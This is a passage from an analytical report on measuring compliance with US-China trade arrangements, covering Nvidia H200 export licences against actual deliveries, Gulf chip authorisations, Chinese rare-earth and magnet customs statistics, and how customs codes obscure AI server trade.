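Probably none of the approved chips had been delivered as of May 11. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Reuters had reported in May that Nvidia had made no deliveries. RedState interprets the House records as showing that no approved chips had shipped by the cutoff date, but Reuters said it was unclear how many approvals had led to shipments.

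Shipments had begun by July 14, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, testified that they were "minimal." Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that his department had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. The South China Morning Post interpreted his remarks as covering both mainland China and Hong Kong.

Nvidia's revenue is the best later evidence. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Hopper is the chip family that includes the H200. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report from December 2025 that cites Reuters, put the price for Chinese customers at about $27,000 a chip. Dividing the revenue by that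 price gives about 89,000 chips.

That estimate could easily be too high. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200, and some of it may have paid for other equipment. But the estimate also leaves out sales from the previous quarter, which Business Today puts at less than 1 percent of data-center revenue. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so those sales were under $1 billion, or at most about 36,000 chips.

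A very different number appeared in November. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cited two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The choice of numerator changes the fill rate enormously:

| What counts as shipped | Chips | Share of 879,868 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October | About 89,000 | 10 percent |
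| The same, plus the most Nvidia could have sold in the quarter before | About 125,000 | 14 percent |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 68 percent |

All three rates are rough. The denominator includes AMD's chips, at least 75,000 of them for Tencent, but the numerators do not. The denominator also leaves out approvals after May 11, such as those Reuters reported in July for a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and two other firms.

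The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would sell for about $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported. Nvidia may have moved the chips but not yet sold them, in which case they would be in its inventory. At its average margin, they would have cost about $4 billion to make, more than half the value of all the finished products it held in July. That is possible, but it would be a lot of stock to commit to one uncertain market. Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong without a Chinese license-holder buying them from Nvidia, or the two sources may have been wrong.

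Nvidia's reported revenue is the firmer evidence of licensed sales, because the company is legally responsible for the figures it reports. It is also consistent with Kessler's testimony and RedState's report that Nvidia told investors it had made only a fraction of its authorized shipments. The export filings could establish what left the United States, but they are confidential.

JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* notes that the license rule counts Hong Kong as China. A licensed chip therefore adds to the fill rate when it reaches a Hong Kong warehouse, even though the internet company in Beijing that ordered it hasn't received it.

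### Why so few chips arrived

The main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government. CNA reports that it let some H200s in, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports by November. Officials were reluctant to deepen the country's dependence on American technology and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running trained AI models). The Information, a technology publication, had reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

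Importing an H200 thus required permission from both the American and Chinese governments, so legal imports could not exceed the smaller of the two approved quantities. If China approved 200,000 chips, at most 23 percent of the chips licensed by the United States could have legally entered the mainland, however quickly Nvidia shipped.

Weak demand is a much less likely explanation. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get all the servers they wanted through official channels. Some had turned to a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with US export rules, though. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them.

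American procedures also slowed deliveries. Nvidia said that licensing had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. In November the company stopped all shipments of licensed Hopper products to China, without giving a reason. The US approvals remained, so license records alone would still show permission for hundreds of thousands of chips that Nvidia no longer planned to send.

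### Authorized chips for the Gulf

In the Gulf, the importing governments want the chips, so the evidence is simpler, but there is less of it. In November 2025, the US government authorized exports to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

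The statement does not define "equivalent." If a weaker chip counted as 0.4 of a GB300, the same authorization would cover 87,500 of them. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two GPUs, although the statement's reference to "chips" suggests that it means single GPUs. On that reading, 35,000 chips would fill about 486 of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems. An auditor would need to see the license itself to know how many machines to look for.

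The agreement that the United States and the UAE reached in May 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times its later authorization. The agreement is not a license, so dividing deliveries by its figure would make slow progress on the plan look like unused permission.

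The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said that the first batch of chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026. His statement is useful because an American license can't show that chips arrived. But he represents a government that wants the plan to look successful, and the report of his statement gives no quantity or recipient. The batch could have held 500 chips or 30,000, and it might have gone to an American company's data center instead of G42's. For Humain, the authorization sets a maximum but doesn't show whether any chips have arrived.

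### When no license is needed

In July 2026 BIS removed the license requirement for advanced chips sent to some buyers in the UAE, namely government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and the subsidiaries of certain American AI companies. Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Everyone else still needs a license, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list themselves.

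The approval for G42 and Core42 will expire in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies." Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. A checker may therefore struggle to tell whether a shipment to G42 in May 2027 was lawful, even with perfect records of it.

The change probably helps deliveries, because nobody has to wait for permission, but it also removes evidence about them. A fill rate can't be calculated for G42's license-free chips, because there is no licensed quantity to compare deliveries with. BIS also no longer receives an application that names the parties and estimates the quantity before anything ships. Congress has fewer records to release, since the House committee could publish the figures for China only because companies had needed to apply for licenses.

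The loss is greatest for servers that go directly from Taiwan to the UAE. They have no US export filing, so the license may have been the only document that gave the US government a quantity. Sellers still have to keep records and check for forbidden users, but investigators would have to know about a shipment and then request its records.

If the UAE published the number of chips that entered the country each year, anyone could instead compare it with the 500,000 in the reported plan. That would measure progress toward a political target. The count would have to come from the UAE's customs service or the data centers, because American licensing would no longer supply even an upper limit.

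The November 2026 rule on remote access changed the UAE's terms again, because the July approvals do not override restrictions on end use. A G42 data center could keep receiving chips without a license if it had few Chinese customers, but would need a license for its next shipment if it had many. BIS would then receive applications, and the chip quantities listed in them, mainly from data centers that admit to having many Chinese customers.

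## Customs statistics on rare earths and magnets

Customs statistics count goods that have crossed a border, so they come closer to measuring delivery than licenses do. Since the Busan truce, American officials, journalists and researchers have relied mainly on Chinese customs figures to judge whether China is supplying enough rare earths. Analysts using these figures have put the American shortfall in magnets at from 9 to 22 percent. Their estimates differ mostly because they compared different months.

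### How China compiles and publishes the figures

When a Chinese company exports yttrium oxide, it declares the product's HS code, net weight, value and destination. China's General Administration of Customs (GACC) adds up the declarations each month and publishes the totals by product and country, but not the names of sellers or buyers.

Three codes cover most of the trade:

| Code | Goods | Example |
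|---|---|---|
| 2846 | Rare-earth compounds, including oxides | Yttrium oxide for coating chipmaking equipment |
| 280530 | Rare-earth metals, including scandium and yttrium | Dysprosium metal for magnet alloys |
| 85051110 | Finished rare-earth magnets | Magnets for hard drives and motors |

Only the first six digits of an HS code are the same worldwide. Code 850511 covers permanent magnets made of any metal, and China adds two digits to separate those that contain rare earths. China also subdivides 2846, so yttrium oxide has its own line.

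GACC releases each month's figures in stages. It published a total for October 2025 on November 7, but did not show which products or countries accounted for the increase from September until it released a full breakdown on November 20 (Reuters, *China's October rare earth exports rise 9% from September*, 2025).

The early total can mislead because it does not show how many magnets went to the United States. In November 2025, the first full month after the truce, China's rare earth exports rose 26.5 percent from October to 5,493.9 tons, according to *China's rare earth exports jump in November after Xi-Trump meeting* (2025). The country figures, released later, showed that magnet shipments to the United States had fallen from 656 tons to 582, according to *China's rare earth magnet exports to US decline in November*.

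The early "rare earth" total doesn't seem to include magnets. China exported 6,150 tons of magnets that November, according to The Standard's *Chinas rare earth magnet exports hit second highest ever in Nov*. That is more than the "rare earth" total. ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) describes the category as ores, metals and compounds.

Dollar totals can mislead too. ANI reports that the value of these exports from China rose 46.4 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while their weight fell 8.7 percent. The average price therefore rose from about $7,600 to $12,100 a ton.

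Even a total in tons can hide a shortage of one material, because cheap rare earths make up more of the weight than scarce ones. Lanthanum oxide is the rare-earth oxide that China and the United States trade most, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Oil refiners use it in catalysts, it cost about $1 a kilogram in 2025, and China doesn't restrict it. If China sent an extra 100 tons of lanthanum oxide and withheld 50 tons of yttrium oxide, total shipments would rise by 50 tons.

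### Six months of exports after Busan

The most careful public study of the truce's effect on trade is the briefing by Evenett that also described China's general licenses. Evenett added up Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 and compared them with the same six months in each of the four preceding years. Using the same months allows for seasonal patterns, such as the Lunar New Year holiday. He set the average of the four earlier periods at 100:

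index = exports from November 2025 to April 2026 ÷ average of the four earlier periods × 100

He also checked whether each new figure fell inside the range of the earlier four. His results for magnets, in millions of kilograms, were:

| Destination | After Busan | Earlier periods | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 33.2 | 25.8 to 28.3 | 125 |
| European Union | 14.1 | At most 11.3 | 136 |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4.59 | At most 4.25 | 122 |
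| South Korea | 3.69 | At most 3.19 | 129 |
| United States | 3.06 | At least 3.20, average 3.35 | 91 |
| Japan | 1.40 | At most 1.18 | 150 |
| United Kingdom | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 96 |

China exported more magnets than in any of the four earlier periods, but the United States received fewer than in any of them, 9 percent below the average and 4 percent below the lowest earlier period.

The American figures for metals look worse but are harder to interpret. China shipped 67,000 kilograms of mixed and alloyed metals to the United States, 60 percent below average. It shipped no neodymium, dysprosium, terbium, cerium or yttrium metal there in the six months. For each of the first four, however, it had also shipped none in at least one earlier period. The Center on Global Energy Policy explains that the United States imported only traces of dysprosium and terbium even before the controls, because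 it had few factories that could process them.

Yttrium is the exception, since the United States had received at least 1,000 kilograms in every earlier period. But this figure covers only yttrium metal. Evenett left out the compounds in heading 2846, which include the yttrium oxide that chip-equipment makers need. He writes in his summary that Washington received "not a single kilogramme of yttrium since Busan," which is easy to misread as covering every form, but China did ship yttrium oxide to the United States in those months.

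Evenett measured how much exports of magnets and metals jump from month to month, using the standard deviation of monthly changes on a logarithmic scale. For magnets it was about 0.25, so a rise of 28 percent or a fall of 22 percent in one month is ordinary. For the most erratic metal it was 3.83, equivalent to a 46-fold rise.

Months with no exports at all are also common. For one metal code, China recorded none to any country in 23 of 62 months, or 37 percent. If such months fell at random, the chance of finding at least one in any half-year would be:

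1 − 0.63⁶ ≈ 94 percent

A journalist looking for a month in which China had "cut off" that metal would therefore nearly always find one, and would be even more likely to find one for a single destination. Magnet trade is much steadier, so the 9 percent shortfall in magnets is better evidence of a real change than most of the zeros for metals.

Evenett thinks the uneven supply has "the whiff of divide and rule," with Europe rewarded for restraint and the United States punished for starting a trade war. The volumes fit that reading, but they also fit weaker American demand after the tariffs, or the fears that led some Chinese suppliers to stop shipping to American customers. Evenett warns that demand affects shipments and that the figures don't reveal motives.

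### Compounds

Chinese exports of rare-earth compounds have recovered much less than exports of magnets. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, tracks the compounds and metals that China put under license in April 2025. Its *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) shows that shipments to the United States recovered briefly in March 2026, declined in April and fell to zero in May. They were 8 tons in June and 29 tons in July, according to its August update. Before the controls, monthly shipments often exceeded 50 tons and sometimes 100.

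All 29 tons in July were yttrium oxide. Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to the United States in September were the second highest since the controls began, but at the low end of monthly levels before the controls, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Rare Earth Trade Report (October 2026)* (2026). Greer, the US trade representative, could therefore complain of a shortage that autumn even though shipments were rising.

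In January 2026, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a conflict over Taiwan. China recorded only 18 tons of yttrium exports to Japan from January to September, down from 887 tons in the same period a year earlier, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026), which cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

Evenett concluded in May that the available data gave "no support" to claims that China had cut off Japanese buyers. He was right about metals and magnets up to April, but badly wrong about yttrium oxide, which his data did not cover. His index for world exports of yttrium metal, 122, is also misleading on its own as a measure of global yttrium supply, because China exports most yttrium as oxide.

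China may be treating compounds and magnets differently on purpose. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, argues that China's strategy is to support domestic manufacturers and encourage them to export finished products. Exporting magnets keeps manufacturing work in China that foreign competitors could do themselves if they bought the oxide instead.

Code 85051110 also covers both controlled magnets, mainly those containing dysprosium or terbium, and ordinary ones. China could therefore export record quantities of ordinary magnets while holding back the heat-resistant ones that car motors need. Silverado Policy Accelerator cautioned in its May update that the return to normal applied only to the volume of magnet exports, because no information on their composition was available.

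### Choosing a benchmark

Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026) used the same Chinese magnet figures as Evenett and found a shortfall twice as large. Chinese magnet exports to the United States averaged 479 tons a month in the first half of 2026, against 586 tons from 2022 to 2024. The exact shortfall is:

1 − 479 ÷ 586 ≈ 18 percent

Evenett's totals, converted to monthly averages, are 510 tons after Busan and 558 tons before it, which gives 9 percent. Both calculations are correct.

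About half of the difference between the two estimates comes from the recent months they cover. Evenett's period includes November and December 2025 but stops before May and June 2026, when shipments were lower. With Bloomberg's months and his own baseline, he would have compared 479 tons with 558 and found a shortfall of 14 percent.

The rest comes from the baseline. Evenett's fourth earlier period ends in April 2025, when China's controls began, so it includes a month of restricted trade. This lowers his average and makes the later figures look better. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 28 tons between the two baselines, though. April 2025 is only one of his 24 baseline months, and shipments did not reach their low of 46 tons until May. Even if April had been as bad as May, it would have lowered his average by only about 23 tons:

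(586 − 46) ÷ 24 ≈ 23

The remaining difference must come from the choice of months. Bloomberg used whole calendar years, while Evenett used only November to April.

Other analysts have compared different periods. Silverado Policy Accelerator compared January to July 2026 with the same months of 2024 and found a drop of 16 percent. The Center on Global Energy Policy compared the twelve months to April 2026 with the previous twelve and found a drop of 22 percent.

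| Source | Recent period | Baseline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett | November to April | Same months, four earlier years | 9 percent |
| Silverado Policy Accelerator | January to July | Same months of 2024 | 16 percent |
| Bloomberg | January to June | All of 2022 to 2024 | 18 percent |
| Center on Global Energy Policy | Twelve months to April | Previous twelve months | 22 percent |

All these comparisons show a shortfall, so the United States is clearly getting fewer Chinese magnets than it used to. The size of the shortfall depends on the benchmark, and the two governments never agreed on one. The best benchmark would be the same months of 2022 to 2024, which would account for seasonal variation and predate the controls. Bloomberg's baseline comes closest, because it averages three years and ends before the controls began.

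Comparisons with 2025 are the least reliable because trade was erratic that year. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Eases Pressure on U.S*, magnet shipments to the United States exceeded 800 tons in January 2025 and fell to around 400 in February. Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026) found that shipments in the first two months of 2026 were 22 percent below those of 2025 but only 11 percent below those of 2024. Comparisons with May 2025 err the other way, by overstating growth. Shipments of 500 tons in May 2026 would have been almost eleven times as large as a year earlier but still 15 percent below the 2022–2024 average.

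Comparing with 2025 also understates the fall in yttrium exports, because China was already restricting yttrium for most of that year. China exported 934 tons worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, down 26 percent from 2025, according to Kyodo. Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, cites a Bloomberg report that yttrium oxide exports were running about 60 percent below their 2023–2024 average.

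### Shipments in the summer and autumn of 2026

American magnet supplies improved after June. Subtracting Bloomberg's half-year total from Silverado's seven-month total gives about 650 tons for July. Shipments fell to 512 tons in August, 20 percent less than in July and 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

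July and August shipments averaged about 580 tons a month, almost the same as in 2022 to 2024, although the August drop looked ominous because those figures came out days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. September shipments were also at about their typical level, Silverado Policy Accelerator reports. Even so, the United States was the only major destination to receive fewer magnets in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024.

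Japan's magnet supplies, by contrast, had been strong in Evenett's study, at about 233 tons a month, but fell to 111 tons in July, 52.2 percent less than a year earlier, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. In August they recovered to about 212 tons, still down 17.1 percent, while shipments of rare-earth compounds to Japan fell 48 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). For September, Kern cites an AFP report that Japan received 4 tons of Chinese yttrium oxide, compared with 51 tons a year earlier.

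GACC's release schedule limits how useful these figures are to the negotiators. The truce extension runs out on January 10, 2027, but the December figures by country are not due until about January 20. Unless China shares its figures early, the two sides will have to decide whether to extend the truce again using monthly data that end in November.

### Comparing Chinese exports with foreign imports

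Every shipment should appear in two sets of statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. Setting these mirror statistics side by side is the usual way to test one government's figures:

gap = recorded imports − recorded exports

relative gap = gap ÷ recorded exports

The comparison works better by weight than by value, because import values often include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't.

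A gap does not show that anyone falsified a record. In the following invented case, China records 500 tons of magnet exports to the United States in March, and the United States records 450 tons of imports from China:

| Reason for the difference | Tons |
|---|---|
| Chinese exports to the United States in March | 500 |
| Left China in March and arrived in April | −60 |
| Left China in February and arrived in March | +40 |
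| Sold to a Mexican buyer while at sea | −25 |
| Chinese magnets that arrived from a warehouse in South Korea | +10 |
| Classified by US customs as motor parts | −15 |
| US imports from China in March | 450 |

The gap is −50 tons, or −10 percent of recorded exports, and all of it can be explained. The magnets that came through South Korea count as imports from China because importing countries usually record where goods were made. China would have listed them as exports to South Korea if the exporter did not know they would be shipped onward.

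Annual comparisons are better than monthly ones because differences in transit time mostly cancel out over a full year, but differences in classification remain. Evenett notes that mirror checks are limited because national codes match only to six digits, while China uses eight to identify each metal. Japan's figures have the same problem. In the first nine months of 2026, Japan recorded about 373 tons a month of metal magnets from China, far more than the rare-earth magnets in China's export figures, probably because the Japanese category includes magnets without rare earths.

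Large gaps have nevertheless revealed smuggling. In 2012 the Chinese government published a white paper on its rare-earth industry that compared its export records with other countries' import records. From 2006 to 2008, foreign customs services recorded between 35 and 59 percent more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving. In 2011, when prices were very high, they recorded more than twice as much as Chinese customs did. The white paper treated the discrepancy as evidence of smuggling, and this evidence is fairly strong because the government had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure to control exports.

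A similar gap has opened for yttrium oxide in Japan. *日中経済関係の現在* (2026), a nippon.com article on Japan's economic relations with China, gives the Japanese import figures. With the Chinese figures from Lianhe Zaobao, the comparison for January to September is:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's recorded exports to Japan | 887 tons | 18 tons | −98 percent |
| Japan's recorded imports from China | 1,011 tons | 215 tons | −79 percent |
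| Gap | 124 tons | 197 tons | |

Japan recorded receiving twelve times as much as China recorded sending. The two sources may define the product slightly differently, since Kyodo's figures are for "yttrium," but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Transit time can explain some of it. Material that left China in late December 2025, just before the stricter controls, would have reached Japan in January. At the 2025 rate of about 100 tons a month, two weeks of trade would amount to less than 50 tons. A rush to ship before the deadline could have increased that amount, but Chinese companies had little warning.

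Trade through other countries could easily explain the rest. Kyodo's figures imply that China's yttrium exports to everywhere except Japan rose from about 375 tons to 916. If buyers in those countries resold a third of that increase to Japan, the resales would account for most of the gap. Chinese exporters may also have disguised some shipments. *日中経済関係の現在* describes a similar mismatch in 2011, when China recorded a collapse in exports to Japan but Japanese imports fell only slightly. It suggests that traders had found ways around the restrictions.

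There is now a strong motive to get extra yttrium out of China. Kern cites prices from the pricing agency Argus of about $1.15 million a ton in Europe and $9,144 a ton in China, so an extra ton taken out of the country could sell for about 125 times its Chinese price.

Japan's import figures are the better evidence of delivery because they count what arrived. They show that China did not impose a complete embargo in practice, but that Japanese companies lost almost four-fifths of their Chinese supply and paid about 60 times as much per kilogram for the rest. Other suppliers provided only 14 tons more than the year before.

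### Supply through third countries

Materials often reach the United States through another country, and China's export figures then list them under that country. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much antimony, had surged to 3,834 tons in about five months. China's figures for direct exports to the United States made the ban look complete.

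Rare earths could take similar routes. South Korea received all 11 tons of the dysprosium that China exported in July 2026 and has taken growing amounts of other controlled materials, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator. Korean factories may be using all of this material. An investigator could check by comparing South Korea's imports of each material with its exports of the same material and the needs of its factories. A Korean company that resold controlled material without China's permission would break its end-user promise, so it might well misdescribe the goods.

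American companies have also legally bought more magnets outside China. Silverado Policy Accelerator reports from import data that US imports of the most common type of rare-earth magnet stayed below 2024 levels by weight in the first eight months of 2026, but that larger purchases from other countries, particularly Japan, made up for part of the drop from China. These magnets can still depend on Chinese materials. Japan is the world's second-largest magnet maker, but it relies on China for about 70 percent of its rare-earth supply chain, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

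The United States imported more rare-earth magnets in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, but their total weight was lower. Silverado Policy Accelerator interprets this as a shift toward smaller magnets, especially in imports from China. If so, a 10 percent fall in weight need not mean that 10 percent fewer products got the magnets they needed, and buyers of large magnets could be doing much worse than average.

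Customs statistics do not count magnets inside finished goods under the magnet code. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, the United States imported 451,575 electric vehicles in 2025, more than half of them from Mexico. At one motor per car and 1 to 2 kilograms of magnet material per motor, these cars contained about 450 to 900 tons, or roughly one to two months of China's direct magnet shipments to the United States. Not all of those magnets were Chinese, but most of the cars came from countries that make few magnets and buy heavily from China.

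If an American carmaker moved a motor factory to Mexico, recorded US magnet imports could fall even though the same Chinese magnets were still entering the country inside motors. Someone who looked only at code 85051110 would see an apparent shortage.

### Demand, refused orders and stocks

Customs statistics record what companies shipped but not how much more they wanted to ship. If American imports of yttrium oxide fall by 30 tons, Chinese officials may have refused a license, or an American company may have bought enough the month before. Evenett suggests that exports could also rise while officials refuse many requests, because demand might be rising faster. Neither government publishes the orders that would show which explanation is right.

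The price of yttrium in Europe rose far above the Chinese price. If European companies were buying less just because they needed less, the European price should have fallen toward the Chinese one. The price gap is therefore good evidence that customers outside China want more than they can get. It doesn't measure how many tons they lack, since a small shortage can raise prices sharply when buyers have no substitute.

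The figures also do not identify buyers. For example, makers of jet-engine coatings may have bought all 29 tons of the yttrium oxide shipped to the United States in July, leaving none for chip-equipment suppliers.

Stockpiles make the effect of a shortfall even harder to judge. A large Japanese electronic parts maker told Kyodo that it was maintaining production with material it already had. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan would run out of yttrium within months, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied it two days later. Customs figures can't show who was right, because they measure what enters the country, not what is already stored there.

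Private traders may hold a lot as well. The head of Asian metals pricing at Argus told Bloomberg that the market always seems thin until someone turns up with about 100 tons to sell, Kern reports. That amount would be more than three times what China shipped to the United States in July.

### Relying on figures from the government under scrutiny

Evenett, Bloomberg, Silverado and the Center on Global Energy Policy all took their export figures from GACC, some through commercial data services, so an error in GACC's figures would affect all four. Their agreement that the United States is getting fewer magnets is therefore not independent confirmation.

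There are decent reasons to trust China's figures for magnet exports. China published them even when they supported American complaints, though an agency that wanted to protect the country's reputation could have recorded a few hundred tons of exports to Germany as exports to the United States. Doing so would also be risky, because the figures would no longer match German or American import records.

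The yttrium figures for Japan deserve more suspicion. China's foreign ministry defends the controls as a way to stop Japan's "remilitarization," so a very low export figure suits its policy. The figure could also be wrong without GACC falsifying anything, because exporters evading the controls would have declared another product or destination, and GACC would have correctly added up their false declarations.

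China could more easily withhold detail than invent numbers. It chose to add the two digits to the customs code that separate rare-earth magnets from other metal magnets, and to list yttrium oxide separately. It could merge either category into a broader one and still follow the international rules. It has already become less open about other parts of the industry. Reuters reported that in 2025 China issued its rare-earth mining quotas without the usual public announcement.

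American import records would then become the main evidence. They come from importers' declarations to US customs, so China can't withhold them, and they cover goods that have arrived. But the US government has its own interest in the dispute, and its product categories don't match China's. A future agreement could address both problems by listing the product codes it covers, requiring both governments to publish monthly weights for them, and setting a deadline for explaining any gap above, say, 10 percent.

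## Customs statistics on AI chips and servers

Customs figures are less useful for accelerators than for rare-earth magnets. China gives magnets their own code and publishes their weight, and one kilogram of magnets is roughly comparable with another. Accelerators cross borders as bare chips, on circuit boards and inside servers, under codes that also cover ordinary computer equipment. Weight doesn't help much either, because most of a server's weight is casing, power supplies and cooling parts. Analysts therefore usually estimate the number of chips from dollar values.

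### Codes for chips, boards and servers

An accelerator's customs code may change twice before the chip reaches a data center, because manufacturers mount it on a board and then install the board in a server.

| HS code | Category | AI goods in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers, as integrated circuits | GPUs not yet on a board | Laptop and phone processors, control chips for cars and washing machines |
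| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some add-in graphics cards | Sound cards |

Nvidia uses customs code 8471.50 for its servers and 8473.30 for its accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Published figures are often less detailed, and many cover the whole of heading 8471, which includes both AI servers and laptops.

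The code for bare chips, 8542.31, is the most misleading of the four. In 2023 the United States imported only $14.8 billion worth of goods under it, or 4.9 percent of the world total, while Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion, according to *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* from the trade-data site OEC. Yet about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a summary of the research organization's work. Most accelerators reach the United States on boards or inside servers, so they do not appear under that code.

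The same problem affects chips of every kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that recorded US chip imports and domestic production account for about half of the chips the country uses. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products.

Six-digit codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, another trade-data site. A country could add digits of its own, as China did for rare-earth magnets. The United States has come closest to doing this for AI accelerators, as a by-product of the 25 percent tariff it imposed in January 2026. Importers must declare an extra tariff number for chips within the tariff's performance limits. But those limits cover a narrow range of products, such as the H200, and most of the trade falls outside them. No country is known to publish separate monthly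 totals for AI accelerators.

An analyst can partly separate AI servers from cheaper goods by their value per kilogram. Suppose AI servers cost $1,600 a kilogram and laptops cost $500, and a country's monthly imports under heading 8471 weigh 1,000 tons and cost $1 billion, or $1,000 a kilogram on average. If the imports contain nothing else, the AI servers' share of the weight, *s*, follows from:

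1,600*s* + 500(1 − *s*) = 1,000

This gives a share of 45 percent by weight and 73 percent by value. The method fails if the imports include other goods that are expensive for their weight, such as data-storage drives, because it counts them as AI servers.

### From dollars to a number of chips

Taiwan exported $1,873.89 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Taiwanese trade data reported by Tom's Hardware. The figure was about $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023.

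Converting the March 2025 figure into accelerators requires a price, and reports of three shipments to Malaysia provide a range. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* and Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describe two that Malaysian customs officers seized. The third appears in a US indictment, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. None of the reports gives the number of accelerators, so the last column assumes eight per server.

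| Shipment | Total value | Per server | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 servers, seized in June 2026 | About $12.9 million | $179,000 | $22,400 |
| 27 servers, in the indictment | $7.6 million | $281,000 | $35,200 |
| 30 servers, seized in October 2026 | $12.2 million | $407,000 | $50,800 |

Suspected contraband is an imperfect source of prices, but two much larger purchases fall within the same range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists a purchase of 10,000 chips for $250 million ($25,000 each) and another of at least 136,000 for $4.6 billion (about $34,000 each).

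The number of accelerators also depends on how much of the trade consisted of AI servers:

| Share of the March exports that was AI servers | At $50,800 each | At $22,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37,000 | 84,000 |
| Half | 18,000 | 42,000 |

The same customs figure is therefore compatible with 18,000 to 84,000 accelerators. AI servers' share was probably closer to all than to half, because Taiwan had sent Malaysia so few computers two years earlier, although some of the growth may have been in ordinary cloud servers. The number of accelerators could also exceed 84,000, because the figure omits any that Taiwan exported as boards under code 8473.30.

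News reports sometimes leave out this uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported that Malaysia's "GPU imports" from Taiwan reached $2.74 billion in April 2025. That figure probably comes from the same broad category as the March one. If so, it also includes the servers' memory, ordinary processors and casings, and perhaps some computers with no GPU.

Changes in import value over time are also hard to interpret. If buyers move from accelerators at $25,000 to newer ones at $50,000, the value of a country's imports will double even if the number of chips stays the same. The country would still gain computing power, because the newer chips are faster. Epoch AI handles this by converting chips into "H100-equivalents," the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. It estimates that about 80,000 chips in one alleged smuggling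 scheme had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s.

China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number from 2022 to mid-2026 but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's estimates. Its share of computing power is smaller because many of its chips are weaker domestic ones.

### Goods built, billed and installed in different places

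Suppose an American cloud company buys 100 servers through its purchasing office in Singapore. A contractor builds them in Taiwan and flies them to a data center in Malaysia. Five accurate records of this sale give four different answers about where it belongs:

| Record | Country it lists |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's export statistics | Malaysia |
| Malaysia's import statistics | Taiwan |
| Singapore's trade statistics | None |
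| The seller's revenue by billing address | Singapore |
| The seller's revenue by customer headquarters | United States |

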